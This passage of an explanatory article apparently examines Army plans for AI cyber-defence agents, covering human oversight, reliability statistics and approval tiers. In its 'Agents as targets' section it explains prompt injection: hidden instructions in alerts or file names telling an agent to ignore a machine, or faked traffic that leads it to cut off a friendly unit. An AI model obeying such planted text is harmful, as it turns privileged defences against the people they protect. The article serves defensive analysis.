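Standard designs would make twins easier to build and keep current. In *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*, Harper (2026) quotes Stanton as saying that automation also requires "the visibility to align with the control". Until operators have that visibility, it is safer to use a twin to reject bad changes than to prove that a change is harmless.

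### Agents as targets

An agent that can block traffic and patch servers needs powerful permissions, and an intruder who takes it over gets those permissions too. Sok warned that a group of vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed than before. Eubank said in April that the Army was in the "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend the AI it used.

Intruders may be able to manipulate an agent without breaking into it. A language model reads alerts, file names and messages, some of which an attacker can write. An attacker could hide an instruction in that text, such as one to ignore a particular machine, and the model might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker could also fake suspicious traffic that appears to come from a friendly unit, so that the agent cuts the unit off.

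The Army plans to limit what an agent can do even if someone has tricked it. Griffin's agents will operate under zero trust and act through separate enforcement points. If those enforcement points accept only a fixed list of commands from each agent, an intruder who controls an agent can use it only to issue those commands. For example, an agent that only sorts alerts shouldn't have permission to change a firewall.

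Attackers' agents have the same weakness. Participants in the April wargame discussed how to lure and manipulate them, Axios reported. In November, Stanton called an incident involving an AI company's models "eye-opening" and said the same defenses apply whether or not such an intrusion is intentional.

### Trusting agents too much

People who repeatedly find an agent's work correct will probably start checking it less carefully. The Cipher Brief raised a similar concern that reducing military planning to a button click could weaken officers' critical analysis. Network staff could likewise lose the skills Stanton wants them to have.

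An unreliable agent can also have a clean record. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100 has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one. If the command then let it perform 10,000 tasks a day unsupervised, it would make about 100 serious mistakes daily. Eubank's statement that no agent has strayed is therefore little evidence of reliability without the number and difficulty of the tasks. That information is especially important because he plans to reduce the guardrails gradually.

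Deciding task by task, as the command does, is a sensible response. The command could also plant known errors in the agents' work to measure how often human reviewers catch them. If the reviewers began missing more of them, the board would have a reason to delay giving the agents more freedom.

### Whether human control is too slow

Stanton's conditions could undermine his argument for automation. If operators must understand every change before it takes effect, agents will have to wait for them, and the department will lose much of the speed it wanted.

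The conflict is smaller if operators gain most of their understanding in advance. They could test a type of response on a digital twin, set its limits and let the agent use it within those limits, much as a commander approves a patrol's rules for opening fire rather than each shot. This approach is compatible with Stanton's demand that operators understand how an agent works and what its actions could cause.

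But knowing how to code doesn't let anyone predict every choice a language model will make. The limits therefore have to hold even when the model chooses badly, and they should be tighter where mistakes do more harm. One way to divide the work would be:

| Action | Result if the agent is wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Block an unknown outside address for ten minutes | A short interruption | Agent acts; a person reviews it later |
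| Disconnect one office laptop | One employee can't work | Agent acts and alerts a person |
| Patch a shared server | Many people may lose a service | Staff test the patch, then approve it |
| Change a circuit carrying combat radio traffic | Troops may lose contact | Operator and field commander both approve |

The Army is considering a related policy, a "risk continuum" in which the level of human involvement would depend on the situation, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The policy might allow agents more autonomy in wartime. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, has acknowledged that policy and legal questions remain.

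Automated attacks may be most intense in wartime, but that is also when a mistaken change to a radio circuit is most likely to lead to deaths. A policy that depended only on whether the country was at war would loosen control over that circuit when mistakes were most dangerous. The Army could avoid this by also setting limits for each circuit, giving agents more freedom on an office network while still requiring people to approve changes to an infantryman's radio link.
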